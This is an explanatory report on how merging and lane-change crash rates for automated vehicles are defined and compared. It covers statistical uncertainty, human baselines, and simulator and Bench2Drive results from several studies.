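# Crash and failure rates of automated vehicles when merging and changing lanes

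## What a merging or lane-change crash rate measures

Automated vehicles steer, accelerate and brake with little or no input from a human driver. They range from cars that assist an attentive driver to robotaxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Joining a motorway and changing lanes are among their harder tasks, because they have to judge gaps in moving traffic, watch ahead and behind at once, and predict whether other drivers will give way. Human drivers find these manoeuvres hard too. *Target Crash Population for Crash Avoidance Technologies in Passenger Vehicles* (Wang, 2019) puts police-reported lane-change and merging crashes in the United States at an average of 503,070 a year between 2011 and 2015, or 8.7% of all crashes. They killed 542 people a year, 1.6% of road deaths, so the typical crash of this kind does little more than damage the vehicles.

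Engineers test these manoeuvres in simulators, on closed tracks and in ordinary traffic, and they tend to summarise each test with one number, such as collisions in 2% of runs or a count of crashes per million miles. Comparing two such numbers is risky without knowing which manoeuvre the vehicle was attempting, what the testers counted as a failure, and how much driving the rate was calculated over.

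### Merges, lane changes and cut-ins

A merge means joining a stream of traffic from a lane that ends, such as a motorway on-ramp. If no gap opens before the lane ends, the vehicle must stop or force its way in. A lane change is a move from one lane to another in the same direction of travel. A vehicle that changes lanes by choice, for instance to pass a slow lorry, can nearly always stay where it is and try again later. A cut-in is a lane change by another vehicle into the space ahead of the tested vehicle, which is the automated vehicle whose performance the study measures. The tested vehicle doesn't choose the moment or the gap and can only brake or steer once the other car starts to move over, so a cut-in test mostly tests reaction.

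Crash statistics often combine merges and lane changes. Wang and Knipling (1994), in *Lane Change/Merge Crashes*, counted them together because the federal database they used had a single code for "changing lanes or merging". The combined total is a poor guide to merging crashes alone. Fitch, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of Lane-Change Crashes and Near-Crashes*, cite an earlier classification in which merging accounted for only 2.5% of lane-change crashes.

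A crash's category also depends on which driver one follows. The same crash is a bad lane change for the driver who moves over and a cut-in for the driver behind. Fitch and colleagues had recordings from 241 people who drove instrumented cars around Washington, DC, for about a year, and found 135 crashes and near-crashes that involved a lane change. In 52 of them, the recorded driver moved into, or nearly into, a neighbouring vehicle. In 51, a neighbouring vehicle did the same to the recorded driver. In the other 32, the recorded driver swerved into the next lane to avoid something ahead. A measure of how well the recorded drivers change lanes would have to exclude the 51 events in which the other vehicle moved over, more than a third of the total.

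The distinction matters even more for automated vehicles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the crashes that operators of automated vehicles must report to the US government with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In same-direction sideswipes, the driverless vehicle was stationary at impact 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. A stationary vehicle is not changing lanes, so most of those sideswipes provide very little evidence of how well the automated vehicle changes lanes.

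### Dividing by episodes, lane changes or miles

A collision rate is the number of collisions divided by an exposure, which is the amount of driving or the number of manoeuvres over which the collisions were counted. Simulation studies usually divide by episodes, where an episode is one run of a simulated test, from its starting positions to success, collision or another end. Rates can also be calculated per lane change, and operators of road fleets generally calculate them per mile.

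Suppose a simulated vehicle runs 1,000 episodes of half a mile each, makes 2,000 lane changes along the way and collides ten times. Its collision rate is 1% per episode, 0.5% per lane change and 2 per 100 miles. All three are correct, and each has its own weakness:

- **Per episode.** The rate depends on how long and how crowded the designer made the episode. Double the length of the road and the rate will probably rise, with no change at all in the vehicle.
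- **Per lane change.** This comes closest to the risk of the manoeuvre itself. But a system that only ever moves over when the next lane is empty will score well, however badly it would cope with a tight gap.
- **Per mile.** A vehicle that stays in its lane for hours piles up safe miles without attempting the manoeuvre. The rate then mixes how risky its lane changes are with how seldom it makes them.

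Using miles also has a practical drawback, because few operators publish them. Jang avoided this problem by comparing only the mix of crash types between automated vehicles and human drivers. Because the comparison doesn't use mileage, it cannot show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often than people do.

The choice of which crashes to count matters as much as the choice of denominator. Jang had to limit the operators' reports to crashes serious enough to compare with police data, and one possible test was whether a tow truck came. Under that rule, same-direction sideswipes appeared 2.2 times as common among driverless vehicles' crashes as among human drivers' crashes. But operators send a tow truck for any vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, damaged or not. When Jang counted a tow only if the *other* vehicle needed one, the ratio fell to 0.34.

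### How an episode can end

The tested vehicle may complete the manoeuvre, hit a background vehicle (any other vehicle in the test), be hit by one, leave the road, or give up halfway and return to its lane. It may also run out of time while still looking for a gap, which is called a timeout and often results from cautious driving.

Studies also need a rule for when a lane change is complete. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020), where a simulated car tries to move left among three others, the lane change succeeds once the car's whole body is in the target lane. This rule doesn't cover anything that happens afterward, even a second later. Whether to count a retreat as a failure is also a judgement call, because competent drivers sometimes abandon lane changes. *A Comprehensive Examination of Naturalistic Lane-Changes* (Lee, Olsen and Wierwille,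 2004) classed about 1% of sixteen commuters' lane changes as aborted, partial or unintentional. A simulated test that scores every retreat as a failure would mark those drivers down for what may have been good judgement.

A "success rate" adds up everything that went right and leaves the rest in one heap. Take two invented controllers, the software that drives the tested vehicle:

| Ending, out of 1,000 episodes | Controller A | Controller B |
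|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre completed | 900 | 900 |
| Collision | 95 | 5 |
| Left the road | 5 | 5 |
| Timeout | 0 | 90 |

Controllers A and B both have a success rate of 90% and a failure rate of 10%, where the failure rate is the share of tests that end badly by the study's own rule. But controller A collides nineteen times as often as controller B. Controller B's timeouts can also be dangerous, since on a real on-ramp a timeout may mean a car stopped at the end of the slip road with traffic coming up behind it. Most passengers would probably still prefer controller B, but a reader who sees only the success rate has no way to tell the two apart.

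### Small samples and zero collisions

Any rate from a test is an estimate, and its precision depends on the number of runs. The usual way to express this is a confidence interval: a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in a stated share of repeated studies, most often 95%. If a share p of n independent episodes ends in collision, and n is reasonably large, the 95% interval is roughly

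p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 100 collisions in 1,000 episodes, the collision rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.1% to 11.9%. Four collisions in 40 episodes also give a rate of 10%, but the interval is 0.7% to 19.3%. The normal approximation used for these intervals is crude with so few episodes, and Wilson's better formula gives about 4% to 23%. A vehicle that scored 10% over 40 episodes could therefore be twice or half as dangerous as one that scored 10% over 1,000.

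The formula fails when there are no collisions. Setting p to zero gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that forty runs without a collision prove the vehicle can never crash. An upper limit can be calculated another way. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of n independent episodes without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that value is close to 3/n when p is small. Statisticians call this result the rule of three.

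If a vehicle has no crashes in 40 episodes, the upper limit on its crash rate is 3/40, or 7.5% (solving the equation exactly gives 7.2%), so it could still crash about once in every 14 attempts. With no crashes in 1,000 episodes, the limit falls to 0.3%, or about one crash in 330 attempts.

That rule assumes the runs are independent. Forty runs from nearly the same starting positions, against background vehicles that always behave the same way, may amount to a handful of different tests. The true uncertainty is then wider than 3/n.

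Estimating a crash rate takes far more tests when crashes are rare. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, calculate that the number of tests needed for a chosen relative precision grows roughly as one over the rate. For a 95% interval that extends no more than a fifth of the rate to either side, a collision rate of 1% takes about 9,500 episodes, and a rate of one in a million takes about 96 million. Zhao and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, which means testing rare dangerous events more often than they occur and then weighting the results back to their real frequency.

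### Near misses and time to collision

Because crashes are scarce, researchers also count close calls. The most common measure is time to collision, the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. In an example from Fitch and colleagues, two cars are 100 feet apart, with the front car travelling at 100 feet per second and the rear car at 120. The gap shrinks by 20 feet every second, so the time to collision is five seconds.

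The time-to-collision calculation assumes that neither driver brakes or speeds up, and it has no meaning unless the gap is shrinking. Zhao and colleagues examined 403,581 cut-ins recorded by a University of Michigan project that equipped ordinary cars in Ann Arbor with sensors, and the gap was shrinking in only 43% of them. A cut-in can be dangerous even when the gap is steady. If a car moves in two metres ahead at exactly the same speed, there is no finite time to collision, but the car could cause a crash by braking slightly.

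Some researchers use distance to define a conflict, which is a dangerously close approach that need not end in contact. Zhao and colleagues mark out a zone in the lane beside the vehicle that is changing lanes, from 4 feet ahead of its front bumper to 30 feet behind its rear bumper. They record a conflict if the automated vehicle enters that zone during the cut-in, and a crash only if the gap between the vehicles falls below zero. They estimate the probability of injury separately, from the speed at which the two vehicles meet, because a scrape at walking pace and a heavy impact both count as one crash.

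Fitch and colleagues instead defined a near-crash by behaviour, as an event in which somebody had to brake, steer or accelerate close to the vehicle's limits. They found 132 near-crashes and 3 crashes, a ratio of 44 to 1. In the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, conflicts were roughly a thousand times as frequent as crashes. The drivers and settings differ, but much of the gap between those ratios must come from the definitions, because being within 30 feet of a car that has just moved over is much more common in dense traffic than an emergency swerve. A conflict rate therefore needs to be reported with its threshold, and no standard multiplier converts it into a crash rate.

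Crash counts miss lane changes that avoid a collision because another driver brakes, but counts of close calls can catch them. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (2025) reports open-road experiments with five cars whose assistance systems change lanes for the driver. Four of the five moved across more gently than a human would, and some took seven seconds or more to complete the manoeuvre. The researchers then simulated three of the five from the position of the driver in the lane the car was entering, and found that the systems might force that driver to slow down to keep a safe distance.

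### How often human drivers crash

Whether a simulated collision rate of 1% is low depends on how often people crash when they change lanes. Nobody counts that directly, but one can estimate it to an order of magnitude.

Zhao and colleagues cite 240,000 to 610,000 reported lane-change crashes a year in the United States, and 2.99 trillion miles driven in 2013. Their Michigan cars recorded 403,581 cut-ins over 1,325,964 miles, or 0.30 per mile. If that rate held nationwide, American drivers would make about 910 billion such lane changes a year, or 1.5 to 3.8 million for every reported lane-change crash.

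Both inputs need checking. The crash range is old. Fitch and colleagues trace it to publications from 1994 and 2001, and its low end matches Wang and Knipling's estimate of 244,000 crashes for 1991. Wang's 503,070 is a better figure because its period, 2011 to 2015, is centred on the year of the mileage total, though it leaves out crashes that a heavy truck set off.

The Michigan cars recorded only lane changes that other drivers made within 75 metres in front of them. Lee and colleagues counted drivers' own lane changes. Their sixteen commuters in south-western Virginia made 8,667 in 23,949 miles, or 0.36 per mile. That is a little above the Michigan figure, as expected, because the Michigan count misses lane changes made with nobody close behind. The Virginia rate is also slightly too low, because Lee and colleagues treated pulling out to pass and pulling back in within 45 seconds as one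 event. Counting these as two lane changes would add about 15%.

Combining each crash count with each frequency gives the number of lane changes per reported crash:

| Reported crashes a year | At 0.30 lane changes per mile (Zhao and colleagues) | At 0.36 per mile (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 (older, low) | 3.8 million | 4.5 million |
| 503,070 (Wang) | 1.8 million | 2.2 million |
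| 610,000 (older, high) | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |

One reported crash per two million lane changes is a fair central guess, but it depends on several assumptions. One is that lane-change frequencies from Ann Arbor and a stretch of Virginia represent the whole country. The Virginia routes were interstates and mostly four-lane highways, while many of the miles Americans drive are on two-lane roads, where there is no second lane to move into. If the national frequency is half as high, the estimate becomes one crash per million lane changes.

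The estimate also covers only crashes reported to the police. Wang and Knipling estimated that 386,000 lane-change crashes went unreported in 1991, in addition to the 244,000 reported. If the same proportion still holds, people have a lane-change crash, reported or not, about once in every 800,000 lane changes. This rate is the fairer comparison for simulator results, because a simulator records every contact. A collision rate of 1% is about 8,000 times higher than this rate, and about 20,000 times higher than the rate for reported crashes alone.

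Some of that difference is deliberate, since test designers fill their episodes with tight gaps and awkward neighbouring vehicles that a commuter meets only occasionally. The simulated 1% and the human rate therefore describe different things, and the ratio does not mean that the software would crash 8,000 times as often as a person on the road. No ordinary number of crash-free episodes could show that the software matches the human rate. Lee and colleagues saw no crash in 8,667 lane changes by real drivers on real roads, but by the rule of three that only puts the rate below about one in 2,900. Showing that a vehicle's rate is below one in two million would take six million independent lane changes without a crash, or more than 16 million miles at the commuters' frequency.

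The comparison also depends on whether exposure is measured in miles or lane changes. Wang's count comes to about 17 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The simulated vehicle described earlier had ten collisions in 2,000 lane changes and 500 miles, so its crash rate is about 11,000 times that of human drivers per lane change and about 120,000 times theirs per mile. The two ratios differ only because the simulated vehicle made four lane changes per mile, while the Virginia commuters made one every 2.8 miles.

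## Two controllers on the same simulated highway merge, 2026

Comparing two controllers in one simulator is easier than comparing software with human drivers, because both controllers face the same road layout, traffic settings and definition of a collision. In April 2026, Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues tested three controllers this way in *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, first at an intersection and then on a motorway merge. In the heaviest merging traffic, one controller collided in 12.2% of episodes and another in 16.7%. The third drove off the road in every episode, so it had no collisions.

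### The three controllers

Model predictive control (MPC) searches ten times a second for the steering and acceleration commands that best follow a set path over the next 16 steps. A hand-written formula scores each candidate plan, with penalties for straying from the path, missing the target speed and driving jerkily. The controller carries out only the first command, then replans using updated traffic data.

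The formula in this version of MPC leaves out other cars, and a separate rule handles them. The rule projects every background vehicle forward at its current speed and heading, checks whether its path crosses the tested vehicle's, and calculates the time to collision. If that time is too short, the rule replaces the target speed with a steady slowdown to a stop. It can't make the car speed up into a gap, which is sometimes safer on an on-ramp.

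The second controller is a neural network that controls the car directly. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how much each update can change the network's behaviour. The network lost 50 points for a collision and 10 for leaving the road, and gained 20 for reaching its destination, with smaller rewards along the way for speed, smoothness, keeping its distance and staying near the middle of the lane.

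In the combined controller, a network trained with PPO picks only the target speed, and MPC drives the car. The slowdown rule can still override the network during both training and testing. Rahmani and colleagues kept the rule on during training because some earlier hybrids had trained with collision avoidance switched off, so their networks learned to guide a car that behaved differently from the one they would later control.

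Both networks were trained at an intersection without traffic lights, the combination's network only in the heaviest of the three traffic levels there. Neither network had been trained on merges before the test.

### How the merge test worked

The tests ran in Highway-Env, a simulator with simplified vehicle physics and idealised roads. The tested vehicle starts on an on-ramp and has to join the highway traffic. Other studies' "merging" results from Highway-Env may come from a different task. The simulator's documentation, hosted by Farama, describes a standard merge task in which the tested vehicle is already on the highway and has to make room for cars coming from the ramp.

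The difficulty depends on the number of background vehicles, with one for easy, two for moderate and four for hard. An episode succeeds if the car reaches its destination safely. It can also end in a collision, a departure from the road or a timeout after 13 seconds.

Each episode has exactly one of these endings, but outcomes can overlap in some other studies. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) counts a merge as successful once the car has moved from the ramp into a zone further along the motorway. One method merged successfully in 89.3% of episodes but avoided a collision in only 48.2%, so at least 41% of its episodes counted as both a success and a crash.

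Rahmani and colleagues ran each controller for 1,000 episodes at each level. The table gives collision rates, with PPO's other failures (leaving the road or running out of time) in brackets.

| Test | Background vehicles | MPC | Combination | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, easy | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% (100%) |
| Merge, moderate | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% (100%) |
| Merge, hard | 4 | 12.2% | 16.7% | 0% (100%) |
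| Intersection, easy | 2 at the start | 10.5% | 5.2% | 5.9% (10.7%) |
| Intersection, moderate | 5 at the start | 22.3% | 17.2% | 26.1% (0.1%) |
| Intersection, hard | 10 at the start | 36.4% | 32.2% | 42.1% (4.6%) |

MPC and the combination completed every easy and moderate merge. By the rule of three, that puts each collision rate below about 0.3% at each level, but it doesn't show which controller is safer. These results also poorly predicted how MPC would perform in heavier traffic, where its collisions rose from zero to 122 with two more cars on the road.

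PPO had zero collisions, but its car left the road within the first few steps and so had almost no exposure to traffic. The rule of three would put its collision rate below 0.1% over 3,000 episodes, but that bound doesn't show that it could drive safely among other vehicles. The steering and acceleration it had learned at the intersection did not suit the new road. The network's inputs also include each vehicle's position on the map, so unfamiliar coordinates may have contributed.

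This failure is weak evidence about reinforcement learning on merges in general. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, a plain learned policy trained on the merge itself avoided collisions in 97.3% of episodes but completed only 59.3% of its merges.

### Why the order reversed

At the intersection, the combination collided less often than MPC at all three levels. Over all 3,000 episodes, its collision rate was 18.2%, compared with 23.1% for MPC, a reduction of 4.9 percentage points, or 21%. On the hard merge, its rate was 4.5 percentage points, or 37%, higher than MPC's. Rahmani and colleagues report the 21% reduction in their abstract but the higher rate on the hard merge only in the body of the paper.

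They suggest that the network learned speed adjustments for traffic arriving from several directions, and that these adjustments interfere with MPC's search for a gap on a merge. That's plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Another possibility is that MPC's slowdown rule works better on a motorway than at an intersection. The rule assumes that other cars hold their speed and heading, which should be wrong more often at an intersection, where cars turn, so a learned speed could improve more on MPC there. Retraining the network on merges would help separate the two explanations. If the combination then beat MPC, the intersection training was probably the cause.

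Excess caution explains very little of MPC's record at the intersection or on the merge. Timeouts and road departures together never exceeded 0.8% of its intersection episodes, although Rahmani and colleagues describe MPC as prone to overly conservative driving that ends in timeouts. On the hard merge, MPC and the combination either merged or crashed every time.

The reversal fits an older result. *Combining Reinforcement Learning with Model Predictive Control for On-Ramp Merging* (2020) also found a learned policy less safe than MPC and less robust in traffic that differed from its training traffic.

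### Testing the difference between two rates

MPC had 122 collisions in 1,000 hard merges and the combination had 167. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's formula) are 10.3% to 14.4% for MPC and 14.5% to 19.1% for the combination. They barely avoid overlapping, which is good evidence of a real difference. But overlap is a crude check, because two intervals can overlap slightly even when a direct test shows a difference.

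Rahmani and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which starts by supposing that both controllers have the same collision risk. In that case, the 289 collisions in the 2,000 episodes fell to one controller or the other by luck. Imagine writing each episode's result on a card, shuffling the 2,000 cards and dealing them into two piles of 1,000. On average each pile would hold 144.5 collisions. The chance that the first pile holds exactly k is

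C(1000, k) × C(1000, 289 − k) / C(2000, 289),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The p-value is the total chance of every deal at least as uneven as 122 against 167, in either direction. Here it is about 0.005, so luck alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 deals.

The size of the difference is uncertain despite the small p-value. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.4 to 7.6 percentage points, so the combination could be slightly worse or much worse than MPC on this merge.

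A gap of a given size is also weaker evidence when the rates are closer to 50%, where chance variation is greatest. The two controllers' rates were 32.2% and 36.4% in the hard intersection test, and 12.2% and 16.7% on the merge. The intersection gap of 4.2 points was nearly as large as the merge gap, but its p-value was 0.053, just over the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Fisher's test treats the two sets of episodes as separate samples. If both controllers drove from the same 1,000 starting positions, McNemar's test would suit the data better. It uses only the episodes in which one controller failed and the other didn't. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, it can need fewer trials when the controllers tend to succeed and fail together.

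Neither test accounts for randomness in training. A network retrained from a different random start might collide more or less often on the merge, and 1,000 episodes with one trained network can't measure that variation.

### The same rates from 100 episodes

If Rahmani and colleagues had run only 100 hard merges per controller and seen 12 and 17 collisions, the rates would be almost unchanged, but the confidence intervals would be 7.0% to 19.8% and 10.9% to 25.5%. Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.42, meaning that if 29 collisions were split at random between two sets of 100 merges, the counts would differ by five or more about 42% of the time.

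A test this small could rank the controllers in the wrong order. If the true collision rates are 12.2% for MPC and 16.7% for the combination, MPC would still collide more often in about 16% of 100-episode comparisons.

*Physical AI* states that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per controller, with a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and a 20% risk of missing a real one. The same calculation for 12.2% and 16.7% gives about 960 episodes per controller, so the 1,000 that Rahmani and colleagues ran were only just enough.

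Large numbers of trials are hard to run on real robots. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one controller succeeds at a pancake task in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. These data are consistent with no difference between the two. With ten times as many attempts and the same success rates (150 of 180 and 110 of 170), the first is clearly better.

In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026) tested a new planner and four alternatives on a simulated on-ramp, with only 20 runs each. The new planner had no collisions, and the alternatives collided in 10%, 15%, 20% and 25% of runs. By Fisher's test, only the difference from the worst alternative is significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.047), and even that evidence is weaker because there were four comparisons.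 The new planner's true collision rate could be as high as 14%.

The stated number of runs needs checking too. Mustafa and colleagues also report 20 runs per method for a merge into a neighbouring lane, but two of their success rates, 37.5% and 56.25%, are impossible with 20 runs. Those rates would match 6 and 9 successes out of 16.

### A 2025 lane-change study with 43 collisions against 40

*A safe lane-changing strategy for autonomous vehicles based on deep Q-networks* (Ran, Liang and Liu, 2025) compares lane-changing methods in a simulation of dense traffic on a five-lane highway. The paper's own method uses reinforcement learning to choose among holding steady, moving left, moving right, speeding up and slowing down. Adding safety terms to its reward cut collisions from 168 to 43.

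They also compared it with three other methods. One was LC2013, the lane-changing model built into SUMO, the traffic simulator they used. Another, which they call BRL-RPF, came from *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020). It trains ten networks together so that disagreement among them can indicate an unfamiliar situation.

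| Method | Unsafe lane changes | Collisions | Collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC2013 | 37.89% | 115 | 19.2% |
| LCD, an earlier learned model | 12.91% | 41 | 6.8% |
| BRL-RPF | 9.8% | 40 | 6.7% |
| Ran and colleagues | 9.4% | 43 | 7.2% |

The last column is each count divided by 600, the number of episodes behind it. Ran and colleagues' method had the lowest share of unsafe lane changes but three more collisions than BRL-RPF. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.82 for 43 collisions against 40, so the difference could easily be due to chance and is no basis for ranking the two methods. The fall from 168 collisions to 43 is far too large to be explained by chance.

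A lane change counts as "unsafe" if the gap to the car in front afterwards is shorter than the distance the tested vehicle covers in one second, about 28 metres at 100 km/h. The gap behind doesn't count, and the network's inputs describe individual cars only when they are ahead. Pulling out in front of a faster car could therefore count as safe, which may be why the lowest unsafe rate did not come with the fewest collisions. Ran and colleagues also built the one-second rule into their reward, so their network was trained on the same measure they later used to compare it.

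The collision counts are even harder to interpret because all 600 episodes were training episodes. A learning network crashes partly because it is trying out different actions, so its total combines collisions from early and late in training, whereas LC2013 doesn't learn. Crash rates during and after training can differ greatly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, the plain learned policy collided in every training episode but avoided collisions in 97.3% of merges once trained.

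Hoel and colleagues tested every learned method on the same 100 episodes, none of which occurred in training, and BRL-RPF learned to complete them all without a collision. The test vehicle was a 16-metre truck and trailer on a three-lane road, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 40 collisions in the later study. A fair comparison between BRL-RPF and Ran and colleagues' method would require stopping the training and running both on new episodes. If their true collision rates were 6.7% and 7.2%, telling them apart would take about 40,000 independent episodes for each method.

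## Merging scores on the Bench2Drive benchmark

Ran and colleagues' comparison with BRL-RPF is harder to judge because the two methods did not drive the same unseen routes. Developers of end-to-end driving models have shared tests of that kind. These models turn camera images, sometimes with laser or radar data, into a planned path or driving commands. The most common test is now *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which has 220 fixed routes and a separate score for merging. The highest merging score so far appears to be 58 routes out of 80.

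### How a route works

The routes run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on a game engine. CARLA redraws the camera images as the car moves, so an early steering error changes the images the model receives afterwards.

Jia and colleagues built five routes for each of 44 traffic scenarios, spreading the routes across CARLA's twelve towns. Each route is a list of map points covering about 150 metres and includes one scenario. The car starts from a standstill, and the test software directs the model throughout the drive with either a target point or a command such as "turn left". One drive along a route is one episode.

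*BLUE* (2026), a paper on a newer driving model, explains that a route counts as a success only if the car finishes it in time and without a traffic violation. The car fails if it hits anything, runs a red light or stop sign, leaves its lane, strays too far from the route or gets stuck. In August 2024, the benchmark's makers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University raised the time limit from 2,000 to 4,000 simulator steps, according to the update log in Thinklab-SJTU's *Bench2Drive* code repository. At CARLA's 20 steps a second, the new limit is 200 seconds. The same update removed the penalty for driving slowly from the driving score, so a car can now wait for a gap without losing points, provided it finishes in time.

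The benchmark's other main metric, the driving score, multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each violation. A collision with another vehicle multiplies that factor by 0.6, so a car that hits one vehicle but completes the route with no other violations scores 60 out of 100, even though the route counts as a failure in the success rate.

### What counts as merging

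Sixteen of the 44 scenarios count as merging, and the merging score is the success rate on their 80 routes. These scenarios include turns at junctions and pulling out of a parking space as well as joining a moving stream of traffic. They also include HighwayCutIn, which is closer to a cut-in than to a merge because the tested vehicle is already on the highway when another vehicle joins from an on-ramp ahead.

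HighwayCutIn is also easy. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a model's camera input with stored information about the same places from earlier drives, which left it with no information about current traffic. The model failed 199 of the 220 routes but passed all five HighwayCutIn routes, because it had learned to slow down before the on-ramp. At least 5 of the 80 merging routes can therefore be passed without detecting other cars.

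Like any success rate, the merging score doesn't separate crashes from other failures, such as a timeout or running a red light.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The first merging scores were poor. In Jia and colleagues' tests, UniAD scored 14.10% and VAD scored 8.11%. Both are networks from 2023 that detect traffic, predict its movement and plan a path in one system. DriveAdapter, another early baseline, scored 28.82%.

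Models from 2025 did better, though not uniformly. *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) lists 25.00% for ORION, 34.67% for DriveMoE and 54.01% for SimLingo, which is built on a language model. A survey, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), gives 32.89% for MindDrive. *Long-Horizon Consistent and Interaction-Aware World Models for Multi-Style End-to-End Driving* (September 2026) reports 45.22% for Crisp-Drive.

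*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports the top two scores. The higher is 72.50%, for TFv6, a model that *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) introduced in December 2025. The other is 71.25%, for TFv6 with its original planner replaced by CLAP-AD, the 2026 paper's own planner. CLAP-AD rates seven candidate speeds for the risk of a collision or of running a red light or stop sign, then drives at one that passes every check.

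The table sets merging beside the overall results that these papers give for the same models.

| Model | Merging score | Driving score, all routes | Success rate, all routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 8.11% | 42.35 | 15.00% |
| UniAD | 14.10% | 45.81 | 16.36% |
| ORION | 25.00% | 77.74 | 54.62% |
| CLAP-AD on UniAD | 31.25% | 74.29 | 49.09% |
| MindDrive | 32.89% | 78.04 | 55.09% |
| CLAP-AD on VAD | 40.00% | 75.04 | 47.27% |
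| SimLingo | 54.01% | 85.07 | 67.27% |
| CLAP-AD on TFv6 | 71.25% | 92.30 | 75.00% |
| TFv6 | 72.50% | 94.70 | 82.1% |

Every model does worse on merging than on the routes as a whole, and the overall figures do not always indicate how much worse. ORION beats CLAP-AD on VAD by seven points in overall success but trails it by 15 points on merging. The public *Bench2Drive* leaderboard ranks models by driving score alone, so it does not show these differences.

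CLAP-AD lowers TFv6's overall success by about seven points but barely lowers its merging score. The losses are in overtaking, which falls from 97.77% to 77.78%, and emergency braking, which falls from 91.66% to 75.00%.

### One route between the top two

TFv6 passed 58 of the 80 routes and CLAP-AD on TFv6 passed 57, so first and second place differ by one route, or 1.25 points. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are 61.9% to 81.1% for TFv6 and 60.5% to 80.0% for CLAP-AD. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1, because 58 and 57 is the most even possible split of 115 passes between two sets of 80 routes.

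By the same test, TFv6's lead over a rival is significant at the 0.05 level only if the rival passes 45 routes or fewer, at least 13 behind TFv6. The 12-route gap between ORION and CLAP-AD on VAD is just short of significance (p = 0.06). The rise since 2024, from about 11 routes for UniAD to 58 for TFv6, is far too large to attribute to chance.

These intervals treat the 80 routes as independent samples of the merges a car might meet. The routes aren't fully independent, because they come in 16 groups of five, and a model that can handle one route in a group will often handle the others, as the HighwayCutIn result suggests. If a model always passed or failed all five routes in a group together, the test would in effect have 16 trials, and the interval around 72.5% would run from about 48% to 88%. The right width is presumably somewhere between that and the width for 80 independent routes.

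Some published scores also can't have been calculated from all 80 routes. UniAD's 14.10% fits 11 successes in 78 routes, DriveMoE's 34.67% fits 26 in 75, and MindDrive's 32.89% fits 25 in 76. Most likely, the missing routes never produced a result and were left out of the calculation. The CARLA simulator often crashes, and Thinklab-SJTU warns that the scores are inaccurate unless the results file holds exactly 220 routes. Counting the missing routes as failures would lower MindDrive to 31.25%, level with CLAP-AD on UniAD. This correction is small but larger than the gap at the top of the table.

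In October 2024, Bench2Drive's maintainers fixed errors in the script that calculates the scores for merging and the other skills, so merging scores from before then may not be comparable with later ones.

### Variation between repeated runs

None of the merging scores in the table has a margin of error, and Jia and colleagues gave none for their baselines. The evidence on how much scores vary is for overall success, not merging.

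Nguyen and colleagues trained each version of TFv6 three times from different random starts and ran each trained model through the benchmark once. Their best version averaged a success rate of 86.8% of routes, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Another averaged 82.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points, or about eight routes. Standard deviations from only three runs are rough estimates, which may be why these differ so much.

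The 82.1% in the table is evidently that second average, since Aghajanzadeh and colleagues quote the same figure. The merging score beside it is exactly 58 out of 80 routes, so it looks like the result of a single run. If results vary as much on merging routes as on the rest, a standard deviation of 3.6 points over all 220 routes implies one of about 6 points, or five routes, over the 80 merging routes. Retraining TFv6 could easily put its merging score behind CLAP-AD's, or well ahead of it.

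The September 2026 paper on Crisp-Drive gives UniAD's success rate as 16.36%, plus or minus 1.62, over several random seeds. Other papers quote the same figure without a spread. New runs would be unlikely to reproduce it to two decimal places, so it is unclear what the 1.62 measures.

Some of the variation comes from the driver rather than the simulator. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues tested two expert driving programs that read the positions of other vehicles directly from CARLA. They ran each program three times on the same hard-braking route. The program that follows hand-written rules drove at the same speeds every time, while the speeds of the one trained by reinforcement learning varied by an average of 3 metres per second between runs.

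### Tuning to a known test

Anyone can download the 220 routes and run them as often as they like. If a developer tests ten versions of a model and publishes the best score, that score will reflect some luck as well as any real improvement. In February 2025 the Bench2Drive team began recommending a ten-route subset, Dev10, for development work to avoid overfitting to the full set.

The choice of settings can affect scores considerably. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran CLAP-AD on all 220 routes with three rules for picking a speed. On UniAD, overall success ranged from 40.45% to 49.09% with no retraining. Their main results use the rule with the highest driving score of the three. If they chose it after seeing those runs, the published figure slightly overstates performance.

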